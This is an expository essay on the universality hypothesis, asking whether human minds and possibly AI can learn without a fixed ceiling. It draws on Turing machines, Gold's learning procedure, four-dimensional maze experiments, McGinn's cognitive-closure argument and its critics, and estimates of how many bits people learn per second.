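# The universality hypothesis: whether human minds, and possibly AI, can learn without a fixed ceiling

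## The claim that learning has no fixed ceiling

The universality hypothesis is the claim that there is a level of learning ability above which a learner can keep learning and improving without a fixed limit. Any learner at or above that level would be a universal learner, though speed, memory and time would still constrain it. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall named the hypothesis in *Self-improving AI* (2007), and the physicist David Deutsch, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have since debated closely related claims. The hypothesis concerns people as well as machines. If humans are universal learners, then a human could in time learn anything that another universal learner comes to know.

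An ordinary computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run, without new parts for each task. Hall asked whether learning machines have a comparable level, at which "a program can improve itself without limit". Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use the name "universality hypothesis" for a different idea, that separate networks learn similar features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that idea.

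### Running any program and learning anything

The comparison goes back to a device that Alan Turing described before electronic computers existed. In *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) started from a person working out a number on paper and reduced the activity to its simplest steps. A Turing machine has a control that is always in one of a finite number of states, a tape of squares that each hold one symbol or are blank, and a table of rules. At each step the machine reads one square, and the rule for its current state and that symbol determines what to write there, which way to move and which state comes next. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* needs only two states. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and goes back to state 1. On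 a blank tape it prints 0101... without end.

Turing then showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. A table of rules is a finite text, so it fits on a tape. The universal machine keeps the other machine's rules on one stretch of its tape and a running record of that machine's state and symbols on another. It finds the rule that matches the latest record, writes out the next record, and repeats. Computational universality is this ability to run any program, given enough time and memory. Some programs would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Something is computable if some program can work it out and finish or, for an endless sequence, deliver each digit after a finite wait. Turing proved that some well-defined questions are not computable even with an endless tape, including whether any given machine will ever print a particular symbol.

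Universal learning is a further claim beyond universal computation. A universal machine runs whatever program it is given, whereas a learner has to work out the program, or an equivalent one, from experience. A laptop with no learning software is computationally universal, if its memory is treated as unlimited, but it learns nothing. Turing (1950) described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Yet any universal computer with enough memory could run the program if given a copy.

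### Descartes's instrument and Turing's child

Long before computers, Descartes called human reason a universal instrument, one with no speciality. He thought a material machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does, and that no machine could hold enough parts to handle every situation in life. He concluded that reason must be immaterial. *Rethinking universality* (Watumull and Chomsky, 2020) ties Descartes's phrase to language, which lets a person form an unbounded number of sentences and fit them to new situations. It also points out that the argument no longer needs a soul, because Turing's universal machine can run every program with one finite set of parts.

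Turing supplied the learning half of the idea in 1950. He estimated that sixty people, working at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand. He proposed instead to write a child's mind and then educate it, and his plan set no point at which the education had to stop. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but because these carry very little information, the teacher would also use a symbolic language. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the better learners, much as natural selection does, but faster.

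The same paper contains an early version of the threshold that Hall went looking for. Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile. In a small pile, a stray neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a pile above the critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought that a smallish proportion are supercritical and may respond with a whole theory, and that animal minds are very definitely subcritical. A small difference in ability could therefore matter a great deal. If each idea prompts 0.9 further ideas on average, a single idea leads to an average of ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the chain dies out. At 1.1, the expected number grows without end. Turing did not regard the comparison as a convincing argument, and described it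 as a recitation "tending to produce belief".

### Hall's two questions

Hall separates the question of whether universal learning is possible from the question of whether humans are capable of it. Even if it is possible, humans might fall a little short of a level that some other mind could reach. Good evidence that humans are universal learners would answer both questions.

Building human-level AI would not settle whether learning has a fixed ceiling. If people built a machine exactly as intelligent as themselves, that machine could build another at the same level, and so on forever, without any of them being better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives an example in *The singularity*. Parents produce human-level minds by having children, but better sex would not make the children geniuses. Parents don't need to understand how a mind works to make one, so making one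 gives them no obvious way to make a better one.

### What "no ceiling" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and a learner can satisfy one of them without the others.

The broadest version of the claim is that no subject is closed to the learner. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence in nearly this way, as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain of tasks, given sufficient time and information. Hall closes with a slightly weaker claim, that a human who is a universal learner can learn anything that any other universal learner can. This leaves room for things that no learner could learn.

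A more mathematical claim is that a learner can learn everything computable. The learner sees the output of a hidden program, one digit at a time, and has to work out the rule. It has no ceiling in this sense if it can succeed for every program.

The remaining claim is that a learner can keep increasing its ability to learn, as opposed to its knowledge. Hall's definition, which involves a program that improves itself, is of this kind. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that get better at improving themselves, which excludes systems that only get better at a task. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) separate systems that improve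 against a fixed outside standard from systems that also rewrite the standard, and find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study the first kind. A learner could also improve forever without ever passing a fixed limit. For example, if its first gain is 1 and each later gain is half the size of the one before, its total gain never exceeds 2.

A simple learner described by E. Mark Gold in 1967 shows how the claims differ. It has a numbered, possibly endless list of rules and always guesses the first one that agrees with everything it has seen. Suppose rule 1 produces 000000…, rule 2 produces 010101… and rule 3, the true one, produces 001001…. After the digits 0, 0, the learner guesses rule 1. The next digit is 1, so rule 1 fails. Rule 2 had already failed on the second digit, so the learner moves to rule 3 and stays there. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal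 Trading* (2026) explains that this method works for any list on which a single algorithm can compute every rule from its number, because each wrong rule before the right one eventually makes a false prediction.

Gold's learner can learn every subject in a world whose subjects are exactly the rules on such a list. Yet it never gets better at learning. It searches for the millionth rule by the same procedure as the first, and nothing it learns shortens the next search. It also cannot learn every computable sequence, since no such list contains them all. Learners that only have to predict the next digit face a related obstacle. For any program that always delivers a prediction, another program can compute that prediction and output the opposite digit every time.

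How much Gold's learner misses is a matter of taste. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) treats listable classes as large enough for most cases of practical interest, but describes the learner as useless in practice because its time and memory needs grow without bound. One can also imagine the opposite, a program that keeps getting better at improving itself within one branch of mathematics but could never learn any botany.

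### Ceilings, rates and biases

A fixed ceiling is a limit on what a learner can ever learn, even with more time, memory or teaching. A rate limit restricts what a learner can learn in a given time but does not in itself rule out any subject. Turing's Manchester program, which replies to sixteen-figure numbers, illustrates a rate limit, because the obstacle to learning all its replies is the time required. There are 10<sup>16</sup> such numbers, counting those that begin with zeros. If the same number always draws the same reply, a person who tried every number, at two seconds each, would have a complete table of replies after about 630 million years.

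Hall treats processing speed in the same way. From Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power for a given price, he predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same cost. The AI could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Hall admits that it is hard not to consider such a mind strictly more powerful than a human one, but he argues that a difference in speed does not imply a difference in what a mind can eventually do. He compares a universal mind to a reptile that keeps growing. The reptile takes bigger bites when it is large, but it could have eaten all the same food when it was small, given enough time.

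Other limits come from the way a learner generalises. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. For example, the line y = x and the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both pass through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), because the curve's added term is zero at each of them. At x = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. Both fit the data equally well, so a learner needs an inductive bias to choose between them. No-free-lunch results in learning theory show that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged over every possible target, with equal weight on each. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from such results that a bias that helps with some tasks must hurt with others.

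A bias puts a fixed ceiling on learning if the learner can't move past it when the data go against it. For example, a learner that can represent only straight lines will never learn a curve, however many points a teacher supplies. A learner that tries lines first and moves on to curves when lines fail is also biased, but its bias only makes curves take longer to learn.

Whether learning has a ceiling also depends on who is learning. A single person has a narrow channel into long-term memory, probably a limited store, and a finite life. Hall argues that the scientific community as a whole escapes these limits, and that its members can try out many biases between them, while one person may stay stuck with the wrong one. He declares the universality hypothesis true on the basis of science as a collective enterprise, but allows that the average individual mind may lie just below the universal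 level.

### The arguments Hall collects

Hall cites animals as evidence against universality. All animals learn, but only up to a clear limit on the kinds of concept they can form, and the same may be true of humans. He also cites programs that learned for a while and then stalled, which led to the idea of a machine that improves itself without bound being called the "bootstrap fallacy". Finally, he reports the argument that any usable learner needs a strong inductive bias, which narrows what it can learn.

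The case in favour is longer. Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal predictor that finds any regularity in any string of symbols. No program can compute it, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. Living cells reproduce themselves, which no engineered factory did when Hall wrote, so a mind might contain a similarly general constructor of concepts. Evolution kept producing more complex organisms, although as a search process it should have stalled at single cells. Many people feel that there is no set limit to what they could learn with enough time and attention. Humans have spread over the whole planet while chimpanzees, with almost the same genes, have not, and Hall thinks only a difference in kind can explain so great a contrast. The argument Hall found most compelling is that a scientific community has no apparent upper bound on what it can learn, and anyone able to build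 one human-level machine could build a scientific community of them.

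## Feeling no limit: the argument from our own experience of learning

Most of Hall's arguments draw on outside evidence, about chimpanzees, cells or the history of science. One of them draws only on the reader's own memory. An adult who has learned to read, drive and keep accounts can usually imagine learning Portuguese or organic chemistry too, and nothing about the earlier subjects hinted that there would be a last one. Hall calls this the subjective argument. In steps, it runs as follows:

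1. Many people who examine their own experience of learning do not feel any set limit to what they could learn, given enough time and attention.
2. The limits they do notice are on how fast they learn and, because they will die, on how much they learn in total.
3. If they had some other kind of limit, they would probably notice it.
4. So people are like slow Turing machines with short tapes, which could be universal if they had more time and more tape.

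Hall does not state the third step, but the fourth does not follow without it. He also offers no survey of how many people feel this way.

The comparison with a Turing machine shows why the third step matters. If a machine has the right table of rules, more time and tape will fix all its failures on computable problems. But a machine whose table only lets it add will also be slow with long numbers and run out of tape on very long ones. An owner who had used it only for addition would blame every failure on a shortage of time or tape, and would have no reason to suspect that it could never sort a list of names. People who notice only their slowness and short lives may likewise have other limits that they have no reason to suspect.

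### What kind of evidence a feeling is

In the first step, Hall reports the absence of a feeling. Failing to notice something is evidence that it isn't there only if we would have noticed it had it been there. Someone who sees no elephant in a kitchen can be confident that there isn't one, but someone who sees no bacteria there has learned nothing about whether there are any.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person starts out thinking a fixed ceiling on human learning is as likely as not, and that 90 percent of minds without a ceiling would feel no limit. If only 30 percent of minds with a ceiling would feel no limit, the feeling raises the probability that human learning has no ceiling from 50 to 75 percent. If 90 percent of minds with a ceiling would also feel no limit, the probability stays at 50 percent, however strong the feeling is.

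Nobody can measure that second percentage directly, because doing so would require a group of minds that are known to have a ceiling and can describe how learning feels to them. The feeling also comes from only decades of learning, whereas the argument concerns what people could learn with unlimited time.

Psychologists can, however, test a related judgement, people's sense of how well they already understand something. At Yale in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 students to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again, and the ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people mistake familiarity with a thing for knowledge of how it works. Little or none of the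 illusion appears when people judge their knowledge of facts, of procedures such as following a recipe, or of film plots. One likely reason is that people notice when they can't recall the name of a capital city, but can picture a key turning in a lock without noticing that they have left out the pins.

These results count against the third step of Hall's argument. The students did not notice gaps in their understanding of everyday objects until they had to write an explanation. People who feel that they could learn anything are presumably generalising from their past successes, and they may have understood some of those things, such as zips and locks, less well than they think. But the results are not evidence for a ceiling, because a student who can't explain a lock can read an explanation and then understand it. The students also corrected their ratings once they had a real task, which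 suggests that attempts to learn difficult things are better evidence than feelings about learning them.

### Pointing home in four dimensions

Hall raises an objection to his own argument, and he calls this objection the flashlight theory of consciousness. Consciousness seems to cover everything because we don't notice what lies outside it. A person searching a dark house with a flashlight sees light wherever they point it, and might conclude that the lights are on. If human minds could not learn some subjects, people might never think of those subjects, and so would still feel unlimited.

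Hall answers with a limit that people do know about. Nobody can visualise a four-dimensional object, because the parts of the mind that represent space handle only three dimensions. But he argues that people can use their general learning ability to find other ways to represent such objects, so that they can manipulate them mentally and predict their properties, and that this gets easier with practice.

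With a little arithmetic, a reader can predict how many corners and edges a four-dimensional cube has without picturing one. Ordinary space has three directions at right angles to one another, and four-dimensional space has a fourth at right angles to all three. Sliding a square along a direction at right angles to it sweeps out a cube, and sliding a cube along the fourth direction sweeps out a four-dimensional cube, or hypercube. A cube has 8 corners and 12 edges. The cubes at the start and end of the slide together give the hypercube 16 corners and 24 edges, and each of the 8 moving corners traces out one more edge, for a total of 32.

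Aflalo and Graziano tested the stronger claim that people can manipulate such objects mentally in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008). They gave five adults a computer game in which the player moves along a corridor, turns three corners, and at the far end has to point straight back to the hidden entrance. The error is the angle between the player's direction and the true one, and random pointing gives an average error of 90 degrees. The mazes had two, three or four dimensions. In the four-dimensional mazes, one bend went left or right, one up or down, and one along the fourth dimension, whose two directions Aflalo and Graziano labelled hot and cold. The screen showed a perspective view, with red and blue tints as a further cue to position along the hot–cold line. The players practised at home for several weeks, usually for 15 minutes to an hour a day, and the program showed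 them their error after every maze.

Players could only move forwards or backwards, so they had to rotate at every corner, and each rotation changed which corridors lay to the left, above or to the hot side of them. This meant they could not treat hot and cold as an extra label on a three-dimensional maze. Memorising mazes would not have worked well either, because the program drew at random from a library of 100 of the 12,288 mazes the design allowed.

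A player could still do fairly well while ignoring one dimension, so Aflalo and Graziano calculated the score of an imaginary player who is perfect in three dimensions and has no ability in the fourth. This player leaves out the first stretch of corridor and points to the start of the second. The four stretches lie at right angles to one another, so if they were equally long, leaving one out would give an error of exactly 30 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 1/√3. With the varying lengths in the game, the average error was 28 degrees. Only an error clearly below 28 degrees would count as four-dimensional skill.

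Aflalo and Graziano recorded these results for the four-dimensional mazes:

| Player | Mazes played | Total minutes | Average error, first 10 mazes | Average error, last 10 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97.2° | 15.7° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 78.6° | 15.6° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64.3° | 7.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62.1° | 16.8° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 72.5° | 28.1° |

Four of the five players finished well below the benchmark. The best player needed less than two hours in the four-dimensional mazes and ended with a smaller error there than in three dimensions (11.6 degrees).

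The first player's error fell quickly over the first 20 mazes, stuck at about 46 degrees for well over a hundred more with no measurable trend, then began to fall again and ended below 16 degrees. An observer who stopped the experiment at maze 140, shortly before the second decline, would have had good statistical grounds for saying that this player had reached a limit. The fifth player stopped while still on a plateau, at almost exactly the score of someone with no four-dimensional ability. Aflalo and Graziano could not tell whether this player was slower than the others or unable to learn the skill. A slow learner and a learner at a fixed ceiling can produce the same record for a long time.

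Other experiments support the same conclusion, though most are just as small. Ambinder and colleagues (2009) showed four adults four-dimensional tetrahedra in virtual reality and asked them to judge the length of a line or the angle between two lines. The subjects received no feedback, so they could not have learned a trick from their scores. The true values still accounted for between 29 and 81 percent of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the condition. Ambinder and colleagues concluded that their subjects relied more on visual imagery than on algebra, but described the imagery as primitive and short-lived. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews this work.

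People differ a good deal. In one experiment that Ogmen and colleagues describe, twelve people explored a hypercube for up to three hours and then had to navigate between checkpoints. Eight succeeded, three did poorly and one dropped out. The Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's page *4D* reports an earlier maze study in which every player improved but only two learned to take all the four-dimensional rotations into account. Familiarity also matters. *The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, describes a pilot experiment in which people had to tell four-dimensional shapes from their mirror images. They scored close to chance when the shapes kept changing and they got no feedback. They did better with feedback, and were nearly perfect with a single familiar shape.

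### Whether calculating is a way of grasping

Sceptics can accept these scores and still doubt that anyone grasped four-dimensional space. Wang, one of Ambinder's co-authors, later objected that a player could solve the pointing task by algebra, keeping a running total for each of the four directions and swapping the totals around at every corner. Wang also noted that length is one-dimensional and angle two-dimensional, even when the lines lie in four dimensions. She therefore asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume, and their estimates rose and fell with the true values. Other researchers then questioned whether even that judgement needs a four-dimensional representation.

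Wang and Street (2013), in *What counts as the evidence for three-dimensional and four-dimensional spatial representations?*, propose a lenient standard under which better-than-chance performance on new shortcuts or new spatial problems counts as evidence, even if the answers are inaccurate or biased. This standard has the merit of treating three and four dimensions alike, since people also make systematic errors about ordinary rooms and streets.

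*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which students viewed wireframe cubes and hypercubes in a virtual-reality headset. In each trial, one object rotated rigidly while another changed shape, and the student had to pick the rigid one. When the students could move their heads, they were right about 97 percent of the time with cubes and about 90 percent of the time with hypercubes. Guessing would give 50 percent. The difference between cubes and hypercubes was not statistically significant, but with only five students the test could easily have missed a real one. He, Nguyen and colleagues call the ability "3 1/2 D perception" because the students could use four-dimensional information, but there was no evidence that they experienced a complete four-dimensional object.

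In ordinary vision, too, people's skill can improve while things look the same to them. In older experiments, people wore glasses that turned the visual world upside down. With practice they could ride a bicycle through city streets, yet the world generally still looked upside down to them. It would be odd to say that they hadn't learned to ride in the glasses.

The useful test for the universality hypothesis is what a learner can do with a subject. A person who keeps four running totals, points correctly in mazes never seen before, and can explain why the totals change places at a corner has learned the geometry, whether or not they can picture it. Someone who has only memorised a list of keystrokes will fail in a new maze. By this test, people can learn four-dimensional geometry, although their visual imagination is limited, perhaps permanently. Someone who thinks that grasping an object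 includes seeing it in the mind's eye will disagree, but would also have to say that nobody grasps radio waves.

But the example answers less of the flashlight objection than Hall needs. People had already noticed and described four-dimensional space as a limit, and mathematicians reached it by extending rules they knew from three dimensions. The objection is about limits that nobody has noticed, or subjects that no extension of familiar ideas would reach.

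### Consciousness as a closed subject

Several philosophers think they have found such a subject. Noam Chomsky divides questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. A mouse can learn many mazes, but never one in which the right turns depend on prime numbers, and he points out that humans are also organisms with a particular biology. Chomsky considers these limits fortunate, because he thinks a mind without them would have no internal structure and so could not discover anything.

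Jerry Fodor reached a similar view, which he called epistemic boundedness, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A mind is epistemically bounded if its organisation restricts which beliefs it can entertain. Fodor argued that every available account of how minds acquire concepts implies a built-in limit on which concepts they can acquire, so there will be thoughts that people cannot think.

Chomsky and Fodor both move quickly from the claim that the mind has built-in structure to the claim that it has a fixed ceiling. Every learner needs an inductive bias, but that bias doesn't impose a fixed ceiling if the learner can move past it, as one that tries lines before curves can. To show that humans have a fixed ceiling, Chomsky and Fodor would have to identify a restriction that people cannot overcome by learning.

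In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn tried to identify a limit on what humans can understand. He defines a mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. Perceptual closure, the inability to perceive a property, does not establish cognitive closure. Humans cannot see ultraviolet light, for example, but they have a concept of it and a good theory. McGinn claims that people are cognitively closed to whatever it is about the brain that produces consciousness.

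McGinn begins from the premise that brains produce conscious experience by natural means, so they must have some property, which he calls P, that explains it. People can look for P directly by examining their own experience or by examining brains.

McGinn argues that neither introspection nor the senses can show how experience depends on the brain. Through introspection, a person knows what pain or the look of red is like, but not how either depends on brain tissue. Through the senses, even with instruments, people perceive the brain as an object with parts arranged in space. McGinn thinks that nothing they could perceive in that way would explain how the object could have experiences.

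That leaves inference, which is how scientists discovered many things that no one had perceived. McGinn replies that such inference stays close to what people have observed. For example, people formed the idea of a molecule by imagining very small versions of the objects they could see. He argues that scientists will only ever need further physical properties of the same general kind to explain physical observations of the brain, so they will never have a reason to introduce P. He concludes that people are "cut off by our very cognitive constitution" from forming a concept of it.

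McGinn finds this consoling. He thinks the link between brain and mind seems magical only because of how human minds work, and that P might be unremarkable to another type of mind. If a universal learner could grasp P and humans could not, humans would not be universal learners in Hall's sense. But if no possible mind could grasp P, humans might still be universal learners, since they would lack nothing that another learner has.

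McGinn's argument depends mostly on the step about inference, which is doubtful. Physicists speak of curved spacetime and quantum states, neither of which is a small version of anything visible. McGinn could reply that these are still physical concepts introduced to explain physical observations, but then he needs a reason to think that P could not be another such concept. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, goes further and says that the closure thesis, as McGinn himself acknowledges, expresses an intuition rather than an argument. He faults the thesis for naive empiricism, for fitting badly with intellectual history, and for disregarding the disciplines whose limits it is meant to define.

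### Two replies to McGinn

Daniel Dennett attacked the comparison with animals, first in a 1991 review of McGinn and then in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so electrons do not puzzle it. People are in a different position because they understand questions about consciousness well enough to be puzzled by them. Dennett asked for a clear case of a creature that is puzzled by a question but could not understand the true answer if given it. Without such a case, he thought, there is no evidence of cognitive closure in humans.

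Dennett also used Chomsky's linguistics to argue against Chomsky's claim that some problems are mysteries humans cannot solve. If a speaker of English can in principle understand any of the infinitely many grammatical sentences, then the speaker should be able to understand the sentences that state the solution to the problem of consciousness. This second reply is weaker than the first, because a reader can parse a sentence in an advanced textbook without understanding it. The solution might also require concepts that English speakers lack and could not acquire, as McGinn believes. Dennett's first reply removes the support that McGinn gets from rats and monkeys, but it does not refute him either, since a mind might be able to form a question whose answer is beyond it.

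Vlerick and Boudry offer a different reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They distinguish two meanings of "understanding". A mind is representationally closed to a truth if it could never arrive at a true theory of the matter. It is psychologically closed if it could have the theory but could never find it intuitive, so the answer would keep seeming baffling. They argue that McGinn conflates the two. His evidence is the feeling that no fact about the brain could make sense of experience, which is a psychological difficulty, but he concludes that a true theory is out of reach.

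Vlerick and Boudry quote McGinn, who says the link between brain and consciousness strikes people as "miraculous, eerie, even faintly comic". A correct theory might still strike people that way. Quantum mechanics, for example, is a theory that physicists state precisely, test and use, though many of them say it never becomes intuitive. The hypercube is another example, and experimenters have measured how well people reason about it.

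McGinn's defenders can answer that a theory of consciousness that left everyone baffled would not have solved the problem, because the problem was to remove the bafflement. Many philosophers do want that from a theory. But the universality hypothesis is about whether there is a ceiling on what people can come to know and use. If people could state the true theory, derive predictions from it and correct mistakes in it, any remaining bafflement would be a fact about their feelings, much like the upside-down view through the inverting glasses.

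### Recognising a blind spot from inside

The disputes about consciousness concern a question that people can at least ask. The flashlight objection also applies to questions that nobody can ask, and a subject closed to human minds in that way would not puzzle anyone. LeCun makes this point against the idea that human intelligence is general. Deutsch, answering the astronomer Martin Rees, denies that brains could have such blind spots.

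People discover some of their own blind spots. Each eye has a small region, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, that detects no light. Nobody sees a hole there, and most people learn of it only by closing one eye and moving a mark across a page until the mark vanishes. People who cannot tell red from green often find out because others can reliably sort things that look the same to them. Both discoveries depend on a second source of information, such as the memory of where the mark was or another person's eyes. People would have no second source for a blind spot that all human minds shared and no instrument revealed.

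A limit that we cannot feel might still leave traces. Suppose the learner that can represent only straight lines receives points from a curve. Every line it tries will miss some of them. If it keeps a record of its errors, it can conclude that something is wrong, even though it cannot represent what. But it would also keep making errors if the points came from a straight line with random noise added. The errors from the curve have a pattern, but the learner would need the concept of a curve to see it. People who persistently fail to predict certain events are in a similar position, since the events may be due to chance or explained by a theory that people have not yet found or could never find.

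A long failure is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit. Philosophers have been stuck on consciousness for centuries, which we would expect if McGinn were right, but also if people were just learning very slowly. A theory of consciousness that people could learn, test and extend would show that McGinn's claim is false, but failing to find one, for however long, would not prove it true.

A proof could establish a limit, which waiting cannot do. Turing could prove that some questions are not computable because he had an exact definition of what a machine can do at each step. A thinker can therefore establish a limit that applies to the thinker too, and know that something lies beyond it without knowing what. Nobody has a comparably exact description of how people form concepts, so nobody can yet offer such a proof about P.

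## How much one person can learn in a lifetime

Hall's argument from experience allows for two limits, on how fast people learn and on how much they can learn before they die. Both show up in ordinary experiments, and researchers have roughly estimated them. The usual unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In Twenty Questions, twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one item from 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, so identifying the item takes 20 bits.

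### Two bits a second into memory

In 1986 Thomas Landauer estimated how fast people add to their long-term memory, using a method described in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988). He reanalysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, the experimenters tested them, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions that people could answer from even a vague memory. To correct for guessing, Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, and counted only the difference as memory. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying. The rate was about two bits per second for every kind of material.

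Turning a test score into bits requires a model of memory. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* explains one of Landauer's, in which each picture gets a random code of a fixed length and people make mistakes when two pictures share a code. There are 1,024 possible 10-bit codes, so after someone has studied 100 pictures, a new picture has roughly a one in ten chance of sharing a code with one of them. When that happens, the person has to guess which picture is the old one and is wrong half the time, so they score about 95 percent overall. Researchers can work backwards from a real score to the length of the code. In an experiment by Brady and colleagues, adults chose correctly 93 percent of the time, which in this model takes 13.8 bits per picture. They may have remembered much more about each picture than the test required.

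Landauer's rate therefore describes what people could show on particular tests. Merkle notes that it excludes skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer later stated this limit in the title of a 1988 paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

### Ten bits a second in action

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated a different quantity, the rate at which people make choices that matter to a task. One of their examples is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key because that doesn't affect the text.

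The rate is low even when finger speed does not limit it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, without having to turn its faces, which works out to 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5.

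Ten bits per second is only a typical value. Zheng and Meister's list runs up to 45 bits per second for reading and 50 for recognising objects. It gives 13 for listening to English but 39 for speech in 17 languages, probably because the second calculation used less of the surrounding context to predict each sound, and so counted more of the speech as new. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, also dispute the idea of a constant rate. They found that the rate at which people correct errors while following a moving target rises with the difficulty of the task, though this may be because people doing easy tasks have no reason to work at their limit.

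A more serious objection is that the figure leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. He still found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that the measurements come from behaviour, so they do not show whether plans or meanings flow faster inside the head.

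Zheng and Meister reply that learning from unconscious experience may involve little information. For example, kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes developed different wiring in their visual cortex. If head movements let a kitten see stripes over a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, learning the new range takes log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a fair answer for the general statistics of a visual scene, but it is less persuasive for a skill like walking, where a child has to adjust many muscles to a particular body. Nobody has measured how many bits that takes.

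### A lifetime in gigabytes

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day over 80 years has about 1.7 billion waking seconds. At 10 bits per second, that person could take in 1.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or about 2 gigabytes. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, the total would be 3.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or about 0.4 gigabytes. Landauer's own estimate of the lifetime total was lower, somewhat over 10<sup>9</sup> bits, but Merkle considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten.

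At one bit per character, a book of 100,000 five-letter words contains about 500,000 bits. The larger total therefore equals about 34,000 books, and the smaller about 6,700. A national library has millions of books, so no one can learn everything in it, but these figures don't rule out reading any particular book.

The 2-gigabyte total includes everything a person acts on and then forgets, such as the manuscript the typist copied last week. The 0.4-gigabyte total includes only what people retained until the test, but it is calculated as if they studied at every waking moment and forgot nothing afterwards. Neither total includes physical skills or measures how useful the information is. Learning which of two theories of gravity is true could provide a single bit, the same as learning the result of a coin toss.

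The number of bits in a subject is also a poor guide to how long it takes to learn. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* estimates how much a person has to learn to know a language. At Landauer's rate, 1.5 megabytes would take about 100 days of 16 hours each, but children need years. They spend some of that time on other things, and they have to work out the words and rules from a great many examples, most of which they forget.

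Storage space is less likely to run out. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between brain cells, by 5 bits each, and get an upper bound of roughly 50 terabytes. At 10 bits per second of waking life, filling it would take more than two million years. The true capacity could be far smaller, because not every combination of connections would make a working brain. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, questions whether synapses hold long-term memories. In the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, most of the small spines that carry synapses are replaced every two weeks, while some memories last for decades. Cook proposes that the cell's machinery for reading its genes stores long-term memories instead.

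If the rate of intake is the tighter limit, a faster connection to the brain may do little to raise it. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with a high-bandwidth implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, because the implant would not speed up the choice of what to say. Jiang expects some gains, such as fewer errors and better feedback during practice, but thinks nobody could copy a physical skill directly into a brain. One pianist's pattern of brain activity would suit that pianist's hands, muscles and past training, so someone with different hands would still have to practise.

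### Finite brains and longer tapes

All of this fits Hall's picture of people as slow Turing machines with short tapes. But a sceptic can argue that a short enough tape limits what kinds of things a person can learn, as well as how much. Hall's comparison relies on a machine that can always get more tape, and a brain cannot grow indefinitely.

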